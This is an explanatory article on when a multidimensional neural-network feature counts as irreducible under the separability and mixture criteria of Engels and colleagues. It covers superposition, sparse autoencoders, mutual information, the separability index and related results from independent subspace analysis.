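# When a multidimensional feature of a neural network counts as irreducible: the separability and mixture criteria

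## Why a plane in activation space may or may not be one feature

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network by breaking its internal computation into pieces a person can understand. Much of the field assumes that each concept has its own direction in a high-dimensional space, and that the position along that direction gives the strength of the concept. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argued that some of these pieces have more than one dimension. They found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, which require a plane rather than a single line.

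It is hard to tell whether a plane in activation space is one feature, because two unrelated one-dimensional features also span a plane. The paper, which first appeared as a preprint in May 2024, therefore proposes a statistical criterion. Roughly, a multidimensional feature is reducible if it can be split into parts that vary independently or parts that don't occur together, and irreducible otherwise.

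### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each activation has 768 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a 768-dimensional space.

A feature is a function that assigns a vector of one or more dimensions to each input in some subset of inputs, and the feature is active on that subset. "This text is about dogs" could be a one-dimensional feature, with a single number for how strongly the text concerns dogs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the value of a feature depends on the text alone, so features exist independently of any language model. A model provides a way to store them. In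 the simplest scheme, each feature gets a direction. To store "dogs" at strength 3 and "question" at strength 2, the network adds three times a dog vector to two times a question vector.

Real networks rarely give every feature its own neuron, meaning its own entry in the activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little.

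For example, three features can share a plane with their unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is active, at strength 1, the activation's projection is 1 along A's direction and −0.5 along B's and C's. Setting the negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. But if A and B are both active at strength 1, the projections along their directions are each 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

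Garg and colleagues calculated how many neurons are needed to represent m features when at most k are active at a time. They required that a linear probe (a fixed direction along which one measures the activation) recover each feature to within a small error. On the order of k² log m neurons suffice, and no scheme can use many fewer. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

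Researchers usually recover the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of non-negative numbers. Its decoder multiplies each number by a fixed vector from a learned dictionary and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the numbers, which drives most of them to zero. A dictionary vector together with its number is called a latent. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and the dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 latents, eight per neuron.

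A latent has one direction and one number, so if a network stores something in two dimensions, the autoencoder has to represent it with several latents, and researchers then have to notice that those latents belong together. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) points out that researchers have often used sparse autoencoders to find multidimensional structure by recombining latents.

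### Two claims inside one hypothesis

The underlying assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and people state it in different ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, that networks encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong version, that they encode all or the vast majority of features this way. Every successful linear probe supports the weak version but gives much less support to the strong one. A single irreducible plane would be a counterexample to the claim that all features are encoded as directions, but hardly to the claim that the vast majority are.

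Another ambiguity bears more directly on planes. In a 2022 paper on superposition, Anthropic researchers called a representation linear if features correspond to directions and the network represents several active features by the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, conceded in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* that this definition had combined two claims. The first, one-dimensionality, is that every feature is a single direction. The second, which he calls mathematical linearity, is that features combine by addition and a feature becomes more intense when its vector gets longer. Neither claim implies the other. A feature could fill a plane and still combine with other features by addition.

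Olah considers mathematical linearity "much deeper" than one-dimensionality. His reason is that most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features turn out to be multidimensional, but researchers would have to reconsider a great many questions, starting with how to think about a network's weights, if representations are not mathematically linear.

Olah argues that linear probes can succeed even when features are multidimensional. Scaling a single point on a multidimensional feature up and down produces a ray with a fixed meaning. For a researcher who only cares about that meaning, the ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. A probe can read it, and adding a vector along it can steer the model's output. Successful probing and steering are therefore evidence for mathematical linearity, but they don't establish how many dimensions a feature has.

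Modell and colleagues write the revised hypothesis as a formula, slightly reworking the version by Engels and his co-authors. The activation is a sum over the features present in the input, and each feature contributes a non-negative intensity times a unit vector that can vary within that feature's subspace. The old one-dimensional hypothesis is the special case in which each unit vector is fixed.

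The Engels paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* when it appeared as a preprint in May 2024. By the ICLR conference in 2025, the title had become *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The longer title is more accurate, because a circle in a plane is evidence against the claim that all features are one-dimensional, but activations can still be sums of features.

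Mathematical linearity is also disputed. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how to formulate the linear representation hypothesis, and describes directions that carry a coordinate, such as the cosine of an angle. Mathematical linearity requires that doubling the value along a direction make the same feature more intense, but doubling a cosine gives a different cosine, or an impossible one above 1. This is a problem if the cosine is a feature in its own right. It seems much less serious if the cosine and sine together form one two-dimensional feature, because doubling both keeps the angle the same and moves the point further from the origin, so length can again represent intensity. Whether the features in a plane obey the scaling rule can therefore depend on whether the plane holds one feature or two.

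### Latitude, longitude and breeds of dog

Any two directions that aren't parallel span a plane, and the 4,096 latents in the dictionary above give more than eight million pairs to plot. Finding a plane in activation space therefore doesn't show that it is one feature. The evidence has to come from how the activations are distributed in the plane. Engels and colleagues give two examples of planes that should not count as one feature.

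One is latitude with longitude. Suppose a network stores the latitude of a place name along one direction and the longitude along another. The two always come together, since every place has both, and the points spread out over a region of the plane just as one would expect of a genuinely two-dimensional feature. Yet knowing how far north a place is gives no information about how far east it is. The paper's position is that two such quantities are not necessarily parts of one feature, however regularly they appear side by side. (The example is an idealisation. Land and cities are not spread evenly over the globe, so for real place names the independence is only approximate.)

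A plane spanned by two dog breeds fails to be a single feature for a different reason. If "poodle" has one direction and "greyhound" another, and no text mentions both, then every point lies on one of two lines and the rest of the plane is empty. Each input needs only one dimension, so the plane is a mixture of two one-dimensional features.

The formal definition has a separate clause for each example because either test alone would miss one of them. Poodle and greyhound are strongly dependent, since the presence of one guarantees the absence of the other, so a test for independence alone would pass the dog plane as a single feature. A test for co-occurrence alone would pass latitude and longitude, because they occur together.

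In the Anthropic note, Olah also asked what separates a multidimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional features that occur together, but he leaned towards a different answer, continuity. If the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" falls between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for one continuous feature. He also thought that any multidimensional feature could probably be understood as a collection of one-dimensional ones, so the choice would depend partly on which description is more natural. He was not at all confident that his definitions would last. Engels and colleagues do not require continuity. Their criterion depends only on the probability distribution of the points, so one can compute it without knowing what the points mean.

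### Entropy, mutual information and rotation

Stating the criterion takes a little probability theory, starting with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in units of bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit; a coin that always lands heads has 0. For two quantities X and Y, the joint entropy H(X,Y) applies the same formula to the probabilities of the pairs.

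X and Y are independent if p(x,y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of values, so that learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Mutual information measures how far they are from that:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

The mutual information between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

This example describes each place name in a collection of texts only by whether the place is north or south of one dividing line and east or west of another. The probabilities are invented.

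| | East | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **South** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each fact alone is as uncertain as a fair coin flip, so its entropy is 1 bit. The two cells with probability 0.4 contribute 0.529 bits each to the joint entropy, and the two with probability 0.1 contribute 0.332 bits each, for a total of 1.722 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1.722 = 0.278 bits. Knowing that a place is in the north removes slightly more than a quarter of the uncertainty about whether it is in the east or west. If all four cells had probability 0.25, the joint entropy would be 2 bits and the mutual information would be zero.

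We can relabel the table for the dogs, with "poodle present or absent" down the side and "greyhound present or absent" across the top. If each text mentions exactly one of the two breeds, and each breed appears equally often, the cells for both breeds and for neither hold 0, and the other two hold 0.5 each. The mutual information is then one bit, the maximum for two binary variables.

Looking at the support would have ruled out independence for the dogs without any arithmetic. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur (for a continuous quantity, the smallest closed region that holds all the probability). When two quantities are independent, any possible value of one can occur with any possible value of the other, so their joint support includes every combination. Latitude and longitude meet this condition in the idealised case, where their joint support fills a rectangle,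 but the dogs don't, because the combination "both present" is missing.

A plane inside a network has no labelled axes like north and east, and the axes on a researcher's plot depend on the method that produced the plot. Rotating the plane about the origin by an angle θ preserves all distances and sends the point (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

This changes the mutual information, sometimes by a lot. Take four equally likely points at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The two coordinates are independent fair coins, with zero mutual information. Rotate the square by 45 degrees and its corners land on the axes, at a distance of √2 from the origin. Each coordinate is now 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each, for an entropy of 1.5 bits, while the joint entropy is still 2 bits. The mutual information has gone from 0 to 1 bit,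 though the points are the same and so are the distances between them. (The correlation is zero in both positions, so the more familiar statistic would have missed the change entirely.)

A researcher who plots the tilted square might conclude that its two coordinates form one feature, even though rotating the square by 45 degrees makes them independent. To avoid this mistake, Engels and colleagues count a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts.

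## The definition of a reducible feature

The criterion starts by defining a feature broadly as a function that is active on some subset of the inputs. In Definition 1 of their paper, Engels and colleagues call this function f and its number of dimensions d_f. Their example is the function that maps each integer token to its integer value, which has one dimension and is active only on integer tokens.

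Almost any function qualifies as a feature. Pairing the latitude of a place name with its longitude gives a two-dimensional feature, and so does pairing its latitude with the number of letters in its name. Definition 2 has to separate accidental pairs like these from features that really need two dimensions, using only the feature's probability distribution, p. This is the distribution of feature vectors produced by applying f to inputs drawn from some distribution of texts. For the integer feature, p is the frequency of each integer among integer tokens.

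The distribution p covers only the inputs on which f is active. If it also included the inactive inputs, recorded as (0, 0), every sparse feature in a plane would count as a mixture, whatever its shape when active. For a feature active on one token in a thousand, for example, 99.9 percent of the probability would be at that single point.

### Rotating, shifting and splitting

Definition 2 transforms the feature and then splits it into two groups of coordinates:

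Rf + c = (a, b).

R is a d_f × d_f orthonormal matrix, meaning that its columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Multiplying by R rotates the space, and possibly reflects it, but never stretches or shears it. Reflections don't affect whether a feature is reducible, because flipping the sign of a coordinate doesn't change whether it is independent of the others. The constant vector c shifts every point by the same amount. Of the d_f resulting coordinates, a contains the first k and b contains the remaining d_f − k. In a plane, a and b are the horizontal and vertical coordinates after the rotation. In four dimensions, k can be 1, 2 or 3, so a and b can have several dimensions.

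Each group must contain at least one coordinate. Engels and colleagues don't state this, but an empty group is independent of everything, so allowing one would make every feature separable. A one-dimensional feature has too few coordinates to split and is therefore trivially irreducible, so the term is only informative for features with two or more dimensions.

A feature is reducible if at least one choice of R, c and k makes the distribution p(a, b) either separable or a mixture. It is irreducible if no choice does, so showing that a feature is irreducible requires ruling out every such choice.

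The distribution is separable if

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b),

where p(a) and p(b) are the marginal distributions, that is, the distributions of a and b taken separately. This is ordinary statistical independence, applied to two groups of coordinates instead of two single numbers. The shift c has no effect on it, because adding a constant to a quantity doesn't change what one can learn from it.

### The mixture formula

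The distribution is a mixture if

p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b), with 0 < w < 1,

and the two terms on the right are disjoint. The symbol δ is the Dirac delta, which stands for one unit of probability concentrated at exactly zero. A factor of δ(b) therefore means that every coordinate in b is 0.

We can read the formula as a way to draw a random point by first tossing a coin that lands heads with probability w. On heads, b is 0 and a comes from some distribution, so the point lands in a flat piece with fewer dimensions than the whole space (in a plane, this is a line or a single point). On tails, the point comes from a different distribution, which may spread over the whole space. The shift c allows the flat piece to lie anywhere, rather than only through the origin.

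The notation is confusing because p stands for several different distributions. If p(a, b) really were the same on both sides, we could subtract (1 − w) p(a, b) from each side and divide by w, which leaves p(a, b) = p(a) δ(b). Every point would then lie in the flat piece, and there would be nothing to mix. This wording is in the ICLR paper and in the last version of the preprint, from February 2025. The first version, from May 2024, worded the formula differently and more clearly. With a separate letter for each distribution, the condition is

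p(a, b) = w q(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) r(a, b),

where q is the distribution of a within the flat piece and r is the distribution of everything else.

*Notes on Geometry Papers*, a reader's summary of the Engels paper, gives an example of a supposedly two-dimensional feature that is really a mixture of two directions. In it, 60 percent of the active tokens use mostly one direction and 40 percent use mostly the other. If we change "mostly" to "only", the example meets the strict condition and fits this formula. Let a be the coordinate along the more common direction and b the coordinate along the other. Then b is 0 for 60 percent of the tokens, so w is 0.6. Swapping a and b gives an equally valid decomposition with w equal to 0.4.

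In this example both parts are lower-dimensional, but the formula requires only one of them to be. A feature with a tenth of its points on a line and the rest scattered over a disc is also a mixture. Engels and colleagues explain disjointness as the requirement that the two parts can't be active at the same time. Assigning every point in the flat piece to q and every other point to r meets this requirement. In effect, a feature is a mixture whenever a positive share, but not all, of its distribution lies in a flat piece.

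If the whole distribution lies in a flat piece, the feature is separable, because b is constant and a constant is independent of everything. A straight line in a plane is therefore reducible, as it should be, even though the mixture formula excludes this case by not allowing w = 1.

The requirement that one part be lower-dimensional is easy to overlook because some plain-language versions of the definition omit it. Engels and colleagues' conference poster, for example, describes a mixture as the sum of two features that never co-occur. By itself, that description would make every multidimensional feature reducible. A disc could be split down the middle into two features, one active on inputs that land in the left half and the other on inputs that land in the right half. These features never co-occur and they sum to the original disc, but each still needs two dimensions, so the split hasn't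 simplified the disc.

### Why there are two conditions

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues say they want to identify representations that fundamentally need multiple dimensions to describe an object or concept. They break this into two requirements. The directions that span the feature should always occur together, however one orients the axes, and the feature should not be a combination of independent lower-dimensional features.

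Excluding mixtures enforces the co-occurrence requirement, because b is 0 at every point in the flat piece, so the feature doesn't use the directions in b there. Excluding separable features rules out independence between a and b.

The appendix also describes an irreducible feature as one that should "fill" its plane, with no region where the probability is concentrated. This is stricter than Definition 2. A circle leaves nearly all of the plane empty, yet it is irreducible under the definition and is the paper's main example. The definition allows probability to be concentrated on a curve and only rules out concentration in a *flat* piece, such as a line.

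The mixture condition also affects how sparse autoencoders represent a feature. For a plane that holds two dog breeds, an autoencoder needs two latents, but only one has to be active for any given text. If the plane is not a mixture, two latents that span it would both have to be active almost every time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expect the autoencoder to learn many latents that point in different directions within the plane. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also studies multidimensional irreducible features and proves a similar result, that the standard training objective favors adding more directions inside the feature's subspace over using a basis alone.

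### Verdicts on simple shapes

Some idealised shapes show how the strict definition works. Unless stated otherwise, every part of the shape is equally likely.

A uniformly filled square is separable. If its sides run from −1 to 1 along both axes, the density everywhere inside is 1/4, the product of the marginal densities, 1/2 and 1/2. A tilted square is also separable, because a rotation can align it with the axes. The square is not a mixture, because a line has no area and so contains none of the probability, which means the square would count as irreducible without the separability condition.

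**The corners of a one-hot encoding form a mixture.** A one-hot encoding represents one of several options by a vector with a 1 in the position of that option and 0 everywhere else. With three dog breeds, the vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are the corners of a triangle. If the breeds are equally common, the line through any two corners holds two thirds of the probability, and the remaining third lies off the line. (One corner would also do as the flat piece, as would any single value with positive probability in another feature.)

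A filled disc is irreducible. It isn't a mixture, because a line has no area. It isn't separable either. In a disc of radius 1, each coordinate can be 0.9 on its own, but both can't be 0.9 at once, because the point (0.9, 0.9) is about 1.27 from the centre. The coordinates are therefore dependent, and rotating the disc doesn't change this because it looks the same from every angle.

Whether latitude and longitude form a reducible feature depends on the texts, even when the function is the same. If the texts mentioned only places on a small round island, with every location equally likely, the pair would be irreducible, as with the disc. Latitude would carry information about longitude, because the range of possible longitudes is narrow near the northern tip. If the island were instead a rectangle with sides running north–south and east–west, the pair would be separable.

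A perfect circle is irreducible. On a circle of radius 1, the vertical coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, but when the horizontal coordinate is 0.9, the vertical coordinate can only be about 0.44 or −0.44. The coordinates are therefore dependent, and they remain so however the axes are rotated. The circle is also not a mixture, because a line meets it in at most two points, and two points have zero probability when the probability is spread smoothly around the circle.

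The outline of a polygon is a mixture because each edge lies on a line and holds a positive share of the probability. Rotating and shifting a regular heptagon so that one edge lies on the line b = 0 satisfies the condition with w = 1/7.

This verdict shows that the strict definition is sensitive to tiny differences in shape. A regular polygon with a thousand sides deviates from the circle through its corners by at most about five millionths of the radius, too little to see in a plot, yet the polygon is reducible, with w equal to 0.001, and the circle is irreducible. No finite sample of activations could settle which of the two a network had produced, so anyone applying the definition to data has to relax it.

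**A product of two circles is separable into two circles.** Suppose a network represents the day of the week on one circle and the month on another, in perpendicular planes. Together they form a four-dimensional feature. The weekday and month of a randomly chosen date are nearly independent, and in the ideal case they are exactly independent. Setting k = 2 then puts the weekday circle in a and the month circle in b, with p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Each circle is irreducible, so neither can be split further.

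### Irreducible features, curves and manifolds

The number of dimensions of a feature is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. This can be larger than the intrinsic dimension of the feature's shape, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the shape. For example, a circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates a point on it, but it is a two-dimensional feature because the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane.

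A feature can form a manifold and still be reducible. A manifold is a shape that looks flat around any point if you zoom in far enough, as a circle looks like a line and the surface of the Earth looks like a plane. The torus, which is the product of two circles, is an example of a reducible manifold.

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Dimensions of the feature | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled square | 2 | 2 | Separable |
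| Three one-hot corners | 0 | 3 | Mixture |
| Filled disc | 2 | 2 | Irreducible |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | Irreducible |
| Outline of a polygon | 1 | 2 | Mixture |
| Product of two circles | 2 | 4 | Separable |
| Surface of a ring doughnut | 2 | 3 | Irreducible |

The doughnut in the last row is also a torus. As with the product of two circles, two angles locate a point on it, one around the ring and one around the tube. But in three dimensions the two circles can't each have their own pair of coordinates. At the top of the doughnut, a point can be at only one distance from the central axis, while halfway up it can be at either of two distances. The point's height and horizontal position are therefore dependent, and no other choice of axes makes the coordinates independent. So the same two independent angles can give a reducible feature or an irreducible one, depending on how the network lays them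 out.

Conversely, an irreducible feature doesn't have to be a manifold. A curved figure eight is irreducible for the same reasons as the circle, but it isn't a manifold because its crossing point looks like an X at any magnification.

In all these cases, the result depends on whether the shape is straight or curved. Suppose a network represents temperature along a gentle arc. The arc is a two-dimensional irreducible feature, because it has no straight part and its coordinates are dependent. If the network had used a straight line, the feature would have been one-dimensional, even though temperature can be described by one number in either case. There is a better reason to use a plane for the days of the week, because Sunday should be next to Monday and no arrangement along a line can close the loop. Definition 2 doesn't distinguish between the closed loop and the arc. Irreducibility therefore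 shows that the *representation* doesn't split into simpler parts, but it doesn't show that the concept needs more than one dimension.

### The multidimensional superposition hypothesis

Engels and colleagues use irreducible features as the building blocks of a revised superposition hypothesis. In the original version, an activation x with d dimensions is a sum of many sparse one-dimensional features, far more than d of them, each multiplied by its own fixed vector. The revised version replaces the vectors with matrices:

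x(t) = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(t).

Here t is the input, and each fᵢ is a sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible feature, set to zero on inputs where it isn't active. The matrix Vᵢ has d rows and one column for each dimension of the feature. For a weekday circle in the smallest GPT-2, Vᵢ would be a 768 × 2 matrix whose columns span the plane containing the circle, and fᵢ(t) would give the input's position in that plane.

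The matrices must be pairwise δ-orthogonal, where δ is now a small number, not the Dirac delta. This means that any unit vector in the space spanned by one matrix and any unit vector in the space spanned by another have a dot product of at most δ in absolute value. With δ = 0.1, every direction in one space is at least 84 degrees from every direction in the other.

Planes take up more room than lines, but Engels and colleagues prove that a great many still fit. If no feature has more than d_max dimensions, there is room for at least

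(1/d_max) exp(C d δ² / d_max²)

matrices, where C is a constant. Their proof starts from a large collection of nearly perpendicular vectors and bundles them into groups of up to d_max. Small overlaps between individual vectors can add up when the vectors are in groups, so the original vectors have to be closer to perpendicular than the finished planes. For planes with δ = 0.1, the vectors may overlap by only about 0.045. This makes the exponent roughly five times smaller than for single vectors, but the number of planes still grows exponentially with d.

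The authors call their hypothesis a stricter version of the original, because one can always write a multidimensional feature as a sum of one-dimensional ones. The version in the May 2024 preprint was clearly stricter, because it also required features to be mutually independent on the inputs where they are active together. The later version drops this requirement, but the sentence introducing the hypothesis still includes independence between features as part of it.

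Without the requirement, the later hypothesis allows the weekday circle to be described as two separate features, its horizontal and vertical coordinates, just as readily as a single two-dimensional feature. Each coordinate is one-dimensional and therefore trivially irreducible, and their directions are perpendicular. Any activation that fits the original hypothesis also fits the later one, since one-dimensional features count as low-dimensional and irreducible. The May 2024 version would have ruled out the split, because the two coordinates are active on the same tokens and are not independent.

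The independence requirement would have been hard to satisfy with real text, though. Text with more about rain probably tends to have more about umbrellas. If a network has a feature for each, and their strengths are correlated when both are active, they would have to be merged into one feature under the May 2024 hypothesis. That feature might then have to be merged with features for clouds and wet shoes, until the result was no longer low-dimensional.

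## Separability: when rotation can split a feature into independent parts

Real activations never satisfy exact independence, so Engels and colleagues soften the condition. Their Definition 3 replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score, the separability index:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

The minimum runs over every rotation and every way of dividing the rotated coordinates into two groups, a and b. A low S means some rotation and division make the two groups nearly independent, and S is zero when the feature is exactly separable.

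In a plane, one angle describes the rotation, and there is only one way to divide two coordinates. Turning the axes by 90 degrees only swaps the coordinates and flips a sign, so angles from 0 to 90 degrees cover every case. For the four corners of a square, the mutual information between the coordinates is 0 bits when the axes are parallel to the sides, 1 bit when they lie along the diagonals, and 2 bits at every angle in between, where each corner has a different horizontal coordinate that identifies it. S is the lowest of these values, 0.

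In more dimensions the minimum covers far more ground. A rotation of four-dimensional space has six angles, and the four coordinates can divide one against three or two against two. A single division that works is enough to make S low. The product of a weekday circle and a month circle therefore has an S of zero, although neither circle splits. A low S establishes that a first cut exists, and a researcher then has to test each part again. (Engels and colleagues compute S only for planes, by trying a grid of angles.)

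### On a perfect circle S is infinite

If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to two values, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Without the horizontal coordinate, the vertical one could be any number between −1 and 1, and specifying such a number exactly takes infinitely many bits. The mutual information between the coordinates is therefore infinite. Rotation doesn't change the distribution, so the minimum over rotations is infinite too.

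Any finite score for a circle must come from noise or from rounding. We can see the effect of rounding by laying a square grid over the circle, so that it just fits, and recording only which cell each point falls in:

| Grid | Mutual information of a perfect circle |
|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0 bits |
| 4 × 4 | 0.25 bits |
| 8 × 8 | 0.92 bits |
| 16 × 16 | 1.85 bits |

Each further halving of the cells adds about one bit, without limit. Similarly, if noise spreads the points from the circle into a thin ring of width w, the mutual information is about log₂(0.39/w) bits, or 2 bits for a width of 0.1 and 5.3 bits for 0.01.

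A gentle arc and a figure eight also have an infinite S, so the exact index can't rank one curve above another. Among curves in a plane, only a straight line has a finite S, because a rotation can make one of its coordinates constant. A filled disc is just as irreducible as a circle under the strict definition, but its S is only log₂(π/e), or about 0.21 bits. A high S therefore partly reflects how thin the shape is, and a modest S doesn't show that a feature splits into independent parts.

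### Independent components and independent subspaces

Statisticians looked for axes that make coordinates independent long before anyone applied the idea to language models. In blind source separation, several sensors each record a different weighted sum of several unknown signals, and the task is to recover the signals from the recordings alone. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined independent component analysis (ICA) as the search for a linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the components, and used mutual information to derive the criterion. He presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated but can't remove other kinds of dependence.

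ICA assumes that every component is a single number. In *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, Cardoso (1998) let a component be a vector whose entries can depend on each other to any degree, as long as the vector is independent of the other components. His example used electrical recordings from a pregnant woman, in which the mother's heartbeat formed a two-dimensional component and the fetus's heartbeat a one-dimensional one. Engels and colleagues draw a very similar distinction between one two-dimensional feature and two simpler ones.

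The approach later became known as independent subspace analysis. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* writes its objective as minimising the mutual information between groups of coordinates over all orthogonal matrices. This is the formula for S, except that it allows more than two groups and is applied to data that have first been rescaled by whitening. Subspace analysis uses the minimisation to find the best axes, whereas S is the minimum value itself, used as a score.

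Theis had already used the word "irreducible" in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, for a random vector that contains no lower-dimensional independent component. His definition allows any invertible matrix, whereas Engels and colleagues allow only rotations. It also has no mixture clause, so the three one-hot corners from the previous section are irreducible under his definition but reducible under theirs.

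Theis also warned about what happens when the assumed model is wrong. He mixed a two-dimensional irreducible component with a one-dimensional one and ran three standard ICA algorithms on the result, 100 times each. None recovered the original mixing matrix, because the data did not consist of three independent one-dimensional components, although two of the algorithms did find the right subspaces. When perfect independence is impossible, he argued, the "most independent" axes depend on the measure of dependence and on the algorithm. Likewise, when the minimum of S is well above zero, the angle at which it occurs may not be meaningful.

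### When the split is unique

Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, proved that under fairly mild conditions there is only one way to split a feature into independent parts, apart from some trivial freedom. The conditions are that the parts do not decompose further and that the feature vector has finite covariance.

Gaussian (normal) distributions need separate treatment. In Theis's earlier version of the theorem, a vector with finite covariance and no Gaussian independent component has exactly one decomposition into irreducible parts, up to the order of the parts and an invertible transformation inside each. If there is a Gaussian portion, the theorem determines the subspace that contains it but not how to split that subspace. *Convolution Skew-$t$ Distributions* (2026) uses the Gutch and Theis theorem, again requiring finite covariance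 and irreducible, non-Gaussian parts, to show that the parts of a new family of distributions are identifiable.

For the idealised weekday and month circles, the theorem means that every split of their four-dimensional space into independent irreducible parts gives the same two planes. One can still choose the axes within each plane, but the distribution determines the planes themselves. Splits into mixtures need not be unique. With three equally common dog breeds, the line through any two corners can serve as the flat piece, and the data give no reason to prefer one of the three lines.

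For a plane, uniqueness follows from an older result that Georges Darmois and V. Skitovich published independently in 1953. Suppose u₁, …, u_N are independent of one another, and form two weighted sums of them:

v₁ = a₁u₁ + … + a_N u_N and v₂ = b₁u₁ + … + b_N u_N.

If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every uᵢ that has a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian or constant.

Rotating a plane by an angle θ produces such sums, since the new coordinates are v₁ = u₁ cos θ − u₂ sin θ and v₂ = u₁ sin θ + u₂ cos θ. Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, both old coordinates appear in each new one. The new coordinates are then dependent if the old ones are independent and at least one of the old ones is neither Gaussian nor constant.

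Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, give an outline of the proof. It uses the characteristic function of a random quantity u, which is the average of e^(iωu) as a function of ω. For a sum of independent quantities, the logarithms of the characteristic functions add. Let L₁ and L₂ be the logarithms for u₁ and u₂. If v₁ and v₂ are independent as well, then

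L₁(ω₁ cos θ + ω₂ sin θ) + L₂(−ω₁ sin θ + ω₂ cos θ) = g₁(ω₁) + g₂(ω₂)

for some functions g₁ and g₂. The left side mixes ω₁ and ω₂ inside each term and the right side keeps them apart. Only polynomials of degree at most two can satisfy this equation, and a quantity whose L is such a polynomial is Gaussian or constant.

The theorem restricts how mutual information can vary with angle. If the mutual information is zero at two different angles within a quarter turn, the cloud must be Gaussian. It must also be round, because the coordinates of an elongated Gaussian cloud are correlated at every angle except the one that lines up with it. A round Gaussian cloud has zero mutual information at every angle, so the exact mutual information is zero at no angle, one angle, or every angle within a quarter turn. *Rigid characterizations of probability measures through independence, with applications* (2024)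 gives a version for any number of dimensions, in which a distribution must be Gaussian if it splits independently along enough different pairs of perpendicular subspaces.

These theorems describe when a split exists and whether it is unique. They don't guarantee that the split matches the features a network stores, and S gives a wrong or doubtful answer in at least five situations.

### Gaussian clouds and Student-t clouds

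Engels and colleagues give the normal distribution as their example of a separable feature. The contours of a Gaussian cloud are ellipses, and rotating the axes to line up with them makes the coordinates uncorrelated. In a Gaussian, uncorrelated coordinates are also independent, so every Gaussian cloud with two or more dimensions has an S of zero, whatever it represents.

A Gaussian cloud is the only round cloud whose coordinates are independent. This result is the Herschel–Maxwell theorem, where "round" means that the cloud looks the same from every direction. *A Proof of the Herschel-Maxwell Theorem* (Mukherjee, 2017) proves it using the law of large numbers. The astronomer John Herschel had assumed both roundness and independence for errors of measurement, and James Clerk Maxwell assumed them for the velocities of gas particles.

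*Characterization of Gaussian Tensor Ensembles* (2025) has a short proof for smooth densities. If x and y are independent, the log density is a sum, g₁(x) + g₂(y), so its slope in the x direction depends only on x. If the density is also round, the log density is a function ψ of the squared distance from the centre, r², so the same slope equals 2x ψ′(r²). This can depend on x alone only if ψ′ is constant, so the log density is a constant minus a multiple of r², which makes the density Gaussian.

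A Student-t cloud can also be perfectly round, but more of its points lie far from the centre. To generate it, one draws points from a round Gaussian cloud and multiplies both coordinates of each point by the same random factor. Its coordinates are uncorrelated whenever the variance is finite. But *Maxwell's hypothesis reconsidered* (2015) notes that the components of a round distribution are independent only if the distribution is normal. So under the strict definition, the Gaussian cloud is reducible and the Student-t cloud is irreducible, although on a scatter plot they differ only in how many outliers they have.

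The softened index S changes little in this case, even though the definition's verdict flips. A Student-t distribution has heavier tails when its parameter, called the degrees of freedom, is lower. The standard entropy formulas give a round Student-t cloud an S of 0.02 bits at five degrees of freedom and 0.06 bits at three. Even at one, where the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, S is only 0.32 bits.

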